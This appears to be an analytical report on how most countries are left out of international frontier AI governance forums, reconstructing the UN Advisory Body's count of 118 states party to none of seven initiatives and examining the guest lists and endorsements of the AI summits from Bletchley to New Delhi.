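# The Exclusion of Most Countries from Frontier AI Governance Forums

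## The forums and what it means to belong to one

Since 2019 governments have set up a growing number of international forums on artificial intelligence. Since 2023 much of this diplomacy has concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most countries have had little part in it. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a United Nations advisory body of 39 experts, found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none of seven prominent initiatives. How much that matters depends on what the forums produce, how states get into them, and what they can do once inside.

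### Who builds frontier AI, and whom it reaches

No fixed technical threshold separates frontier AI from other AI. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies the word "frontier" to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and to some narrower systems that could cause harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses it for particularly capable general-purpose AI. Under either definition, the frontier moves as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is.

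Training a frontier model takes computing power, data and engineers on a scale that only a handful of firms can assemble. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of these models. That year, the United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", so the model counts probably understate how concentrated frontier development is. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

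The supply of chips is even more concentrated. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and NVIDIA in the United States designs them. Each company has at least 80% of the world market for its step. A government that wants its own frontier model has to buy from suppliers it does not control, and it also has to find the money and the engineers.

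Frontier AI also affects people outside the countries that build it. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and a user in Lagos or Lima relies on a system for which a company elsewhere chose the training data, safeguards and release conditions. The United Nations Advisory Body pointed out that national rules apply only within a country's borders. By reducing the risk before release, a leading AI company can often do more about a harmful use than most governments can do alone.

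Checking the company's work is also hard, because government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model themselves. Safeguards also work better in some places than in others. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. The United Nations Scientific Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile-money platforms, a pattern that existing safeguards may not fit.

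AI adoption is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Bengio and colleagues. Low use limits some harms, but it offers little protection from the cybersecurity and biotechnology risks that especially concerned the governments at Bletchley, since a cyberattack can harm people who don't use AI.

### Four kinds of forum

What distinguishes the forums, for a country outside them, is the way in.

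Some forums have a fixed membership. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. In 2023 it launched the Hiroshima process, through which it agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Other countries could support the results later, without becoming members of the G7, through a Friends Group that began in May 2024. By October 2025, 57 countries and one region had joined the group, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

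At summits, by contrast, each host chooses whom to invite. The United Kingdom convened the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where what the UK government (2023) called "leading AI nations" reached an agreement. The participants were 28 countries and the European Union. Later summits were held in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

A state can join a treaty after others have finished writing it, but it signs the text they wrote. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a broader subject than frontier AI. The first signatories included the United States and Israel, and Irish Tech News quoted the organisation's Secretary General describing the convention as an open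 treaty "with a potentially global reach". By mid-June 2026, when Albania signed, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories.

Finally, the UN has bodies open to every member state, such as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 under a General Assembly resolution that CADE, a digital-policy project, dates to August 2025. In *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, promised every government an equal seat and developing countries "full standing to shape outcomes". This is an organiser's description, since the ITU helps to run the Dialogue. Governments use the Dialogue to exchange practices and build common approaches, but it does not legislate.

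The international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, doesn't fit neatly into these categories. It has a fixed list of members, like a club, but its members are technical offices. The Advisory Body used broader categories and grouped the AI summits, the G7, the G20 and the Council of Europe as "plurilateral", meaning forums of some states but not all. That label is accurate for all of them, but it doesn't distinguish states that could sign immediately from those that must wait for an invitation.

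### Almost all the texts are voluntary

The declarations, principles and codes these forums have produced carry almost no legal force. The United Nations Advisory Body wrote in 2024 that "compliance rests on voluntarism". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

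The Council of Europe's convention is the main exception. A state that signs it signals support, but takes on its obligations only once the state ratifies and the treaty enters into force. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but the table in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Dutch government's treaty database, runs to June 2026 and gives no ratification date for either.

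A country outside these forums has therefore missed the discussion in which others settled what counts as a risk, what developers should disclose and which problems deserve attention, though it has seldom missed a vote on rules that bind it.

### Five meanings of participation

Diplomats and journalists use "participation" for at least five different things, and a state can have any of them without the rest.

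A country is invited when a host or an organisation offers it a place, and it attends when it sends a delegation, whose rank can be revealing. Every UN member had a seat at the Global Dialogue, but the United States took part only at working level, with a senior adviser from a White House office delivering its remarks, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

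Endorsing a text means publicly supporting it, which does not require attendance. New Zealand is not on the list of countries represented at Bletchley, yet it joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

A member of a forum keeps its place from one meeting to the next, with whatever rights the forum's rules give members. Signing a forum's founding text does not guarantee membership. Germany and Italy both signed the Seoul Statement of May 2024, the founding document of the safety institutes' network, and were potential members. Neither was on the list of members when the network began work that November, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

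Shaping the agenda or the draft means deciding what the meeting discusses, or writing and amending what it adopts. It is the hardest of the five to observe, because a published list of signatories doesn't show who wrote the text. The United Nations Advisory Body noticed that the major initiatives devoted little space to access to computing power, help with building skills and institutions, and the use of AI in armed conflict. It took the neglect of some regions' priorities as a sign that those regions were underrepresented. However, a country's priorities can also be neglected because it took part but failed to persuade the others.

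### Kenya as an example

Kenya is among the best-connected African states in AI diplomacy, and its record shows how unevenly the five can be spread. It was represented at Bletchley in 2023 and is named in the declaration. In 2024 it became a supporter of the Hiroshima process by joining the Friends Group, which *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications records in an entry dated 14 May. The G7 had agreed the principles and the code by then, so Kenya endorsed a finished text.

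Kenya is a full member of the network of safety institutes. The US government announced in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last founding place, four months after other governments had signed the Seoul Statement. Kenya took part in the launch, and the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists it with nine other members in the network's mission statement. *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, from the Kenyan public broadcaster KBC, called it the first and only African country in the group. When the network changed its name in December 2025, replacing "safety" with "measurement" and "evaluation", the UK government still listed Kenya as a member.

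Kenya was invited to the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026 and had a place in the discussions. Tanner and colleagues name it as one of five partner countries, with Brazil, Egypt, India and South Korea, that France involved throughout. None of the five is a G7 member. Kenya also has a nominee on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. The nominee can comment on drafts, but the writing team keeps full discretion over the content.

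Kenya had its clearest chance to shape an agenda on a related subject, military uses of AI. In 2024 it co-hosted a conference in South Korea where about 60 countries endorsed a blueprint, according to ADF Magazine, a periodical on African security. The Dutch treaty database shows no Kenyan signature on the Council of Europe's AI convention. A tally that gave each country a single mark for "participating" could therefore score Kenya high or low, depending on which of these facts it included.

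### The UN's regional groups

Many figures on who takes part in AI governance use the UN's five regional groups. According to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*, the groups exist to distribute seats in UN bodies fairly among regions. The United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* lists the current membership as follows.

| Group | States | Some of the members |
|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa |
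| Asia-Pacific | 54 | China, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Tuvalu |
| Eastern European | 23 | Estonia, Poland, Russia, Ukraine |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Mexico |
| Western European and other | 29 | Australia, Canada, France, Israel, Türkiye |

The figures add up to 193 only if the United States and Türkiye are each counted in the Western European and Others Group alone, as they are for elections. The United States formally belongs to no group, and Türkiye takes part in both the Western European and Asia-Pacific groups.

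The groups follow electoral geography rather than wealth or technical strength. Six of the G7 countries fall in the Western group for elections, while Japan shares a group with Afghanistan and the Pacific islands. A single percentage for Asia-Pacific therefore combines some of the world's most and least equipped states.

### Main events, 2019 to December 2026

The early entries follow the United Nations Advisory Body's survey, and most of the 2026 entries follow Tanner and colleagues. The dates of the New Delhi summit come from BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the release date of the UN panel's report comes from the United Nations (2026).

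- 2019: The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, and the G20 each adopt principles on AI.
- 2021: UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopts a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- 2022: A Council of Europe group starts drafting a convention on AI.
- 2022: Ministers of the Global Partnership on AI issue a declaration.
- 2023: The G7 launches the Hiroshima process and agrees its principles and code.
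- October 2023: The UN Secretary-General forms the High-level Advisory Body on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI summit at Bletchley Park.
- March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- May 2024: The Hiroshima process Friends Group begins.
- May 2024: South Korea hosts the second AI summit in Seoul.
- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its convention for signature.
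- September 2024: The Advisory Body publishes its final report.
- September 2024: UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- 21 November 2024: The network of AI safety institutes starts work in San Francisco.
- February 2025: France hosts the third AI summit in Paris.
- July 2025: China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization.
- August 2025: The General Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
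- December 2025: The United States launches Pax Silica, a partnership on technology supply chains.
- 16–20 February 2026: India hosts the fourth AI summit in New Delhi.
- 15 May 2026: The European Union ratifies the Council of Europe's convention.
- 15–17 June 2026: G7 leaders meet AI company executives in Évian.
- 1 July 2026: The Scientific Panel releases its preliminary report.
- 6–7 July 2026: The Global Dialogue holds its first session in Geneva.
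- July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization.

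## How the UN body found 118 states in none of seven initiatives

The figure of 118 comes from a chart in the Advisory Body's final report, which the UN launched on 19 September 2024. The experts noted which governments had joined each of seven international AI initiatives, then counted the UN members that had joined none. Officials and researchers still quote the figure, sometimes as evidence of things the experts did not measure.

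### Who made the count

UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose the Advisory Body's members from government nominees and people who answered a public call. The terms of reference provided for 38 members and a member secretary, balanced by gender, age, region and expertise. According to IISD, a think tank that reports on UN processes, the final body had 39 members from 33 countries.

Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for digitalisation, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-chaired the body. Several other members also came from companies that build or sell frontier AI, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan came from China, and Anna Abramova from Russia. Nighat Dad of Pakistan and Craig Ramlal of Trinidad and Tobago came from countries that the body later counted among the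 118.

The body's members all served in a personal capacity. The United Nations describes the report as a majority consensus, which no member had to endorse in every detail. A small secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy supported the work, and donors paid for it. The body consulted governments, but they did not negotiate or approve the count.

The Advisory Body went on to recommend new UN forums, so a large gap in existing forums helped its case. Anyone can check its arithmetic, but its interest in the result is a reason to look closely at which initiatives it chose.

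### Seven initiatives and a rule for counting

The sample runs from 2019 to 2024. The right-hand column below shows how many UN members took part in each initiative, according to the participants' lists as of mid-2024.

| Initiative | What it is | UN members |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Recommendations on trustworthy AI, which non-members of the OECD can also adopt | 46 |
| G20 AI Principles (2019) | A shorter text based on the OECD's, from a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia | 19 |
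| Council of Europe drafting group (2022–2024) | The committee that wrote the Framework Convention on AI | 56 |
| GPAI Ministerial Declaration (2022) | A statement by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body founded in 2020 | 28 |
| G7 Ministers' Statement (2023) | A text from the year in which the G7 launched the Hiroshima process | 7 |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | The agreement reached at the first AI summit | 28 |
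| Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024) | A text from ministers at the second summit, separate from the Seoul Statement on safety institutes | 27 |

Only the last three initiatives deal mainly with the most advanced systems. The others cover AI in general, so the Advisory Body measured participation in AI governance as a whole, not just in frontier AI governance.

The Advisory Body counted a state as a party if its government had endorsed the text. "Party" here implies no legal duty, although the word usually means a state bound by a treaty. Because the Council of Europe's convention opened for signature only two weeks before the report came out, the Advisory Body instead counted the states that had helped write it.

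It also did not count a country as a party just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. The EU joined the Bletchley Declaration, for example, but Austria does not count as a party because its government did not join separately.

The Advisory Body excluded from its sample UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the two resolutions on AI that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, because it wanted to examine initiatives outside the UN. It also omitted texts from a single region, such as the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The Council of Europe is a regional organisation too, but states from the Americas and Asia-Pacific joined the group that drafted its AI convention, and the Advisory Body classed the convention as interregional, a choice that affected the result more than any other.

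Under these rules, seven states were party to all seven initiatives. Two were party to six, five to five, seven to four, ten to three, 23 to two and 21 to one. The remaining 118 were party to none.

The seven states party to all seven initiatives are the members of the G7. In its press release, as quoted by IISD, the UN stressed that "only seven" of its 193 members were party to all the initiatives. But one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7 itself, so the count could not have exceeded seven. Without that statement, Australia and Türkiye would also be party to all the initiatives, bringing the count to nine. The count of 118 states party to none of the initiatives doesn't have this problem.

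### Rebuilding the count from the lists

The Advisory Body's chart names only the seven countries at the top. The country names and calculations that follow are this report's own. They come from checking each initiative's participants and counting the states that appear at least once.

1. Start with the Council of Europe's 46 member states, all of which took part in the drafting. The total is 46.
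2. Add the non-members in the drafting group. The Council of Europe's *artificial intelligence* page names Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. It also names the Holy See, which is not a UN member. The total is 56.
3. Add the supporters of the OECD principles who are not yet on the list: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Egypt, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea. The total is 63.
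4. Add the remaining G20 countries: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The total is 69.
5. Add Senegal, the only new name from the Global Partnership on AI. The total is 70.
6. Add the new names from Bletchley: Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates. The total is 75.

The G7 statement and the Seoul declaration add no new states. The seven initiatives therefore include 75 states: the 46 members of the Council of Europe and 29 others. The remaining 118 of the UN's 193 member states are in none of them.

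A reconstruction of the list could reach 118 with the wrong countries, so the regional figures are a useful check. By the Advisory Body's count, the 118 states comprised 48 of the 54 in the African group, 44 of 54 in Asia-Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western European and Others Group.

The lists match the UN body's count for every regional group. Africa has six participants (Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa), which leaves 48 states outside all seven initiatives. Latin America and the Caribbean has eight (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), which leaves 25. For Asia-Pacific, the steps above give nine obvious participants, from China to the United Arab Emirates. The tenth is Cyprus, a Council of Europe member that belongs to the Asia-Pacific group at the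 UN. In Eastern Europe, only Belarus is in none of the initiatives.

The lists also reproduce the rest of the distribution:

| Initiatives joined | States | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
| 6 | 2 | Australia, Türkiye |
| 5 | 5 | Israel, Mexico, Netherlands, South Korea, Spain |
| 4 | 7 | Argentina, Brazil, India, Ireland, Singapore, Switzerland, Ukraine |
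| 3 | 10 | Belgium, Chile, Czechia, Denmark, Indonesia, New Zealand, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| 2 | 23 | Among them China, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates |
| 1 | 21 | Among them Colombia, Egypt, Russia, Senegal and South Africa |
| 0 | 118 | Among them Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Vietnam |

The exact match depends on dates. Later lists of OECD supporters include Saudi Arabia, and using them would move it from three initiatives to four. New Zealand would also move to four if its endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration, made after the report came out, were counted. Neither change affects the count of 118, since both countries were already in at least one initiative.

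### How far the result depends on the sample

Most of the seven initiatives have little effect on the count of 118, because their memberships overlap heavily. Without the OECD principles, the count would rise to 120, because Colombia and Egypt are in none of the other six initiatives. It would also rise to 120 without the G20 principles, because of Russia and South Africa, and to 119 without the Global Partnership on AI, because of Senegal.

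The number of states in none of the initiatives would still be 118 if the G7 statement, the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul declaration were removed on its own. Removing both the Bletchley and Seoul declarations would raise it to 123, because Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates appear in no other initiative.

The Council of Europe drafting group is the exception. Sixteen states qualify through it and nothing else:

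- ten in Eastern Europe: Albania, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Croatia, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro and North Macedonia
- four very small Western European states: Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco and San Marino
- Cyprus and Uruguay

If the drafting group is not counted, the number of states in none of the initiatives rises from 118 to 134. Almost all of the change is in Europe. The number of Eastern European states in none rises from one to 11, nearly half of the region's states, while the African figure stays the same. Europe's near-complete participation therefore depends heavily on one organisation that nearly every European state belongs to. Being in the drafting group may also have meant little for some of the 16 additional states. A government was counted as taking part whether its representative rarely spoke or wrote half the text.

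The committee behind the convention has since gained observers. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page now lists Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana, all among the 118. Counting them as participants would reduce the number to 115, but under the Advisory Body's rule they would remain among the 118 because they were not in the group that negotiated the convention.

A sample restricted to frontier AI would give a much larger number. Only 30 UN members were involved in the G7 statement, the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul declaration. These were the 28 countries at Bletchley, plus Mexico and New Zealand, which joined at Seoul. The other 163 states were in none of the three, so 163 is a better answer than 118 to the narrower question of how many states had no part in writing or endorsing texts on the most capable models by September 2024.

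#### Adding the later summits

The Advisory Body expected its analysis to be out of date within months. Two summits have since produced declarations with many more supporters than the Bletchley Declaration.

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi has the support of 90 countries, as well as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Comparing the 90 names with the 75 above leaves 29 newcomers:

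- eight in Africa: Botswana, Ethiopia, Gambia, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Seychelles and Tanzania
- 14 in Asia-Pacific: Bangladesh, Bhutan, Cambodia, Fiji, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Oman, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan
- seven in Latin America and the Caribbean: Bolivia, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago

Adding New Delhi to the original seven therefore reduces the 118 to 89.

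Counting the AI Action Summit statement, issued in Paris in February 2025, removes only two more states, which leaves 87. The Canadian prime minister's website lists 58 states as signatories, including the Vatican, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Five of those states are among the 118, but Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Morocco also endorsed the New Delhi text, so only Djibouti and Thailand are new. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs, one more than the Canadian list, so the true figure could be 86.

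| UN group | States | In none, original sample | Without the Council of Europe group | With New Delhi and Paris added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 | 48 | 39 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 45 | 29 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 26 | 18 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **All** | **193** | **118** | **134** | **87** |

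Seventeen months after the Advisory Body reported, roughly a quarter of the 118 states it counted had signed at least one comparable text. The share of states in none fell from 81% to 54% in Asia-Pacific, but only from 89% to 72% in Africa. The 87 states still in none include Pakistan, Vietnam, Malaysia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The New Delhi declaration is mostly about access to AI, skills, science and energy use. Its one paragraph on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and the signatories only "take note" of most of its projects, which are voluntary. Newcomers such as Ethiopia and Bangladesh have now joined an international text on AI, but not one that deals with frontier risks as the Bletchley Declaration did.

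#### Relaxing the exclusions

The figure of 118 depends most on what the UN body excluded from its count. The General Assembly unanimously adopted its March 2024 resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. If joining a UN consensus counted as endorsement, including the resolution would reduce the 118 to zero.

The rule about regional organisations matters nearly as much. All 54 states in the African group belong to the African Union. If its continental strategy counted for each of them, the 48 African states among the 118 would drop out, leaving 70. The African Union Commission also signed in Paris, and if that signature counted for every member, the 87 would fall to 48, none of them in Africa.

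There are good reasons for the Advisory Body's choices. A government that joins a consensus in New York may have had no part in shaping the text, and a regional commission's signature doesn't show that 54 governments considered the matter. Still, the sample was meant to find out how representative the forums outside the UN are, and leaving out the forums that include every country made it almost certain that many countries would be in none. The 118 figure is evidence about selective forums, not a count of countries that have never agreed to any international text on AI.

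African states remain the most likely to be in none of the initiatives, and Western states the least likely, whichever single initiative is removed. In the sample restricted to frontier AI, however, the share of states in none is slightly higher in Eastern Europe (22 of 23, or 96%) than in Africa (51 of 54, or 94%). Ukraine is the only Eastern European participant in that sample.

### What the count cannot show

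The count gives every endorsement the same weight, so it is a poor measure of a state's influence. China appears in two of the seven initiatives, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Luxembourg and Malta also appear in two, though Malta has far less influence over frontier AI than China. The Advisory Body noted that representation was uneven "even of leading AI nations", and China is the clearest case.

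The count also doesn't distinguish between states that were never invited and states that declined. The report's summary describes whole parts of the world as "left out", which suggests that others excluded them. That is right for the G7 and the G20, which a country cannot simply decide to join. But non-members can adopt the OECD principles, as Egypt and Peru did. Some of the 118 may have seen no benefit in adopting them, or had no official with time to look into it.

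Even the best-connected states sometimes refuse to sign. According to CSIS, the United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the Paris statement, and a British spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance". A tally of endorsements would not distinguish their absence from Pakistan's.

The count also doesn't reflect population. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts for as much as Pakistan, with about 250 million. The 75 participants, which include China, India, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, together have roughly 70% of the world's people, based on recent population figures. The states in none of the initiatives make up 61% of UN members but only about 30% of the world's population, or some 2.4 billion people. Which percentage is more relevant depends on whether the complaint is about the equality of states or about people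 whose governments had no part. Even the 30% figure understates the exclusion, because a government's signature doesn't mean that its citizens had any say.

Finally, under this method the number of excluded states can only fall, because a state that has joined anything still counts as a participant however little it does afterwards. Fourteen of the 75 did not endorse the New Delhi declaration, among them Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye. A count based on New Delhi alone would put 103 states outside, 16 more than the cumulative figure of 87.

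### A separate count of AI policies

Sehajleen Kaur, Katherine Aguirre and Robert Muggah collected 734 AI policy instruments from 78 countries and regional organisations for *Governance Gaps* (2025), published by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank. The instruments include laws, national strategies, government programmes, recommendations and voluntary commitments, issued by governments, companies or charities. Most are domestic, whereas the Advisory Body looked only at agreements between states.

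The imbalance is severe here too. The United States alone accounts for 131 instruments, the United Kingdom for 50 and the whole of Sub-Saharan Africa for 15. High-income countries produced 74% of the total. But the gap has been narrowing. The share from developing countries, often called the Global South, rose from 20% of the instruments issued in 2017 to 38% in 2024. Between 2015–2019 and 2020–2024, the number from Latin America and the Caribbean rose from 14 to 31 and the number from Sub-Saharan Africa from three to 12, though both started very low.

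Countries that write similar amounts of AI policy can differ in how many international initiatives they join. The Igarapé Institute found 27 instruments in China, 26 in Australia and 25 in India, but Australia is in six of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives, India in four and China in two.

The Igarapé researchers took much of their material from an OECD database and earlier surveys, then searched Google for what these had missed. Those searches supplied 19% of the entries from the Global South but 11% of those from richer countries, which suggests that the standard sources cover developing countries less well. A government that publishes little online would appear to have done little. The number of documents is also a poor guide to their force, since only about 4% were laws or binding agreements.

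The breakdown by income also contains an error. It lists three instruments in total for upper-middle-income countries, but China, which the World Bank places in that group, has 27 in the same database. Some rows were probably swapped. The gap between high-income countries and the rest is much larger than this error, but the figures for the poorer groups are unreliable.

The review's conclusion also misstates the UN finding, claiming that 118 countries "have not put forth nor are bound by any international AI policy instruments". The Advisory Body examined only seven initiatives and deliberately excluded the UN texts that the 118 had helped to adopt. Being bound also doesn't distinguish the 118 from other countries, because six of the seven initiatives are non-binding and the seventh was still being negotiated for most of the period.

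The Advisory Body counted participation in the seven initiatives and did not examine national policy, so other readers are wrong to take the 118 to be countries with no AI policy of their own. Mauritius published a national AI strategy in 2018 and Vietnam did so in 2021, and both were among the 118.

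## Whom the four AI summits invited and who signed

Two of the seven initiatives in the UN count were declarations from AI summits. Whether a country could join them depended first on the host government, which decides whom to invite. The summits have no charter, secretariat or membership rules, and attending one does not entitle a country to attend the next.

Between November 2023 and February 2026, the number of states endorsing the main summit text rose from 28 to 90. The table sorts the endorsers of each text by UN regional group, leaving out the EU, other organisations and the Vatican. The attendance figures are rougher than the rest because some count government delegations and others seem to count every country that anyone came from.

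| Text | Hosts | Countries present | States endorsing | African | Asia-Pacific | Eastern European | Latin American and Caribbean | Western European and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 to 30 | 28 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 21 May 2024 | South Korea, United Kingdom | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | South Korea, United Kingdom | At least 19 | 27 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
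| Paris statement, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | More than 90 | 57 | 7 | 11 | 14 | 4 | 21 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | About 118 | 90 | 12 | 24 | 16 | 13 | 25 |
| *All UN members* | | | *193* | *54* | *54* | *23* | *33* | *29* |

All five regional groups gained endorsers between the first summit, at Bletchley, and the fourth, in New Delhi. The Western group had the highest share of its states endorsing at both. Eastern Europe rose from the lowest share to the second highest, which left Africa last. In New Delhi, 22% of African states endorsed the text, half the Western group's share at Bletchley.

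### Bletchley Park's short guest list

The British government wanted a small meeting. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited attendance to around 100 participants and promised places to "a small number of countries", along with academics, companies and civil society groups, that had "already done thinking in this area". In a speech the week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said he was bringing together the countries "most advanced in using" AI (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). The radio station LBC reported that he had previously spoken of a gathering open to "like-minded" countries.

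These descriptions fit different countries. China is advanced in AI, but Britain would hardly consider it like-minded. Sweden seems to meet all three descriptions, yet it was left out. The descriptions are too imprecise to determine a guest list, so the British government had plenty of discretion.

The UK government's official list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides the host, seven international organisations, 46 universities, research bodies and civil society groups, and 40 companies and related organisations. The total of 120 is somewhat above the planned limit, and more of the names come from industry than from governments. There was good reason to invite the companies, since only they could describe their unreleased models. But the limit on numbers can't by itself explain why so few countries came, because the host could have made room for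 another dozen governments if it had wanted them.

UKTN (2023), citing Sifted, reported that by 7 September 2023 Britain had invited only six of the EU's 27 members: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The same six appear on the final list, along with the European Commission. UKTN also expected South Africa to attend, but it is not on the list, and we can't tell from the list whether it declined or was never invited.

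Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states to endorse the declaration, and Brazil and Chile were the only Latin American ones. Ukraine was the only state from the Eastern European group. No state from the Caribbean, Central Asia or the Pacific islands endorsed it. The 28 countries hold about 60% of the world's people on recent population figures, mostly because they include China and India, but the meeting left out about six in seven governments.

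The table gives a range because the British lists of countries at the summit differ. New Zealand is a confirmed attendee on the list of 31 October but is not among the countries represented in the declaration, which it joined a year later. Chile is in the declaration but not on the October list. A UK government policy paper on the expert panel launched at the summit adds Mexico to the countries represented.

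Countries without an invitation had few other ways to contribute. The UK government held four official events before the summit, all with British organisations: the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society. In a statement to the UK Parliament afterwards, a minister mentioned feedback from "hundreds of UK stakeholders". People elsewhere could join question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn and watch a livestream of the keynote speeches.

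### The argument over China

Britain's decision to invite China drew criticism from many quarters, including the prime minister's own party, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* reported that she was "deeply disturbed" by it and thought no reasonable person could expect China to keep to anything agreed at the summit.

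In a written answer published in the UK Parliament's *China* (2023), a minister defended the government by arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks while shutting out a leading AI nation. Sunak also argued in his speech that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

This is a strong argument for inviting China, but it would also justify leaving out most other countries. It bases a state's claim to a seat on the fact that its companies build the technology, so a country that only uses frontier AI, or is harmed by someone else's use of it, has no such claim.

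China attended part of the summit, but British and Chinese accounts differ on whether it took part in the second day. Before the meeting, The Independent reported that Chinese officials would join the first day of discussions but not the second, which was for like-minded countries. Afterwards, the Chinese science ministry said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain had not listed China among that day's participants, that Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and that British officials declined to explain why.

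According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders from ten countries and the EU also met ten AI companies in a much smaller session on the second day to discuss testing the next generation of models. The countries were the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The other 18 of the 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration were not included, among them all the African, Latin American and Eastern European ones. The participants said they would look to support testing skills in "developing country partners", although those countries had not taken part in the discussion.

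At the summit, Wu called for more "representation and voice of developing countries" in AI governance, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. China had an interest in making this argument, since it had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks earlier and was seeking those countries' support.

### Objections from civil society

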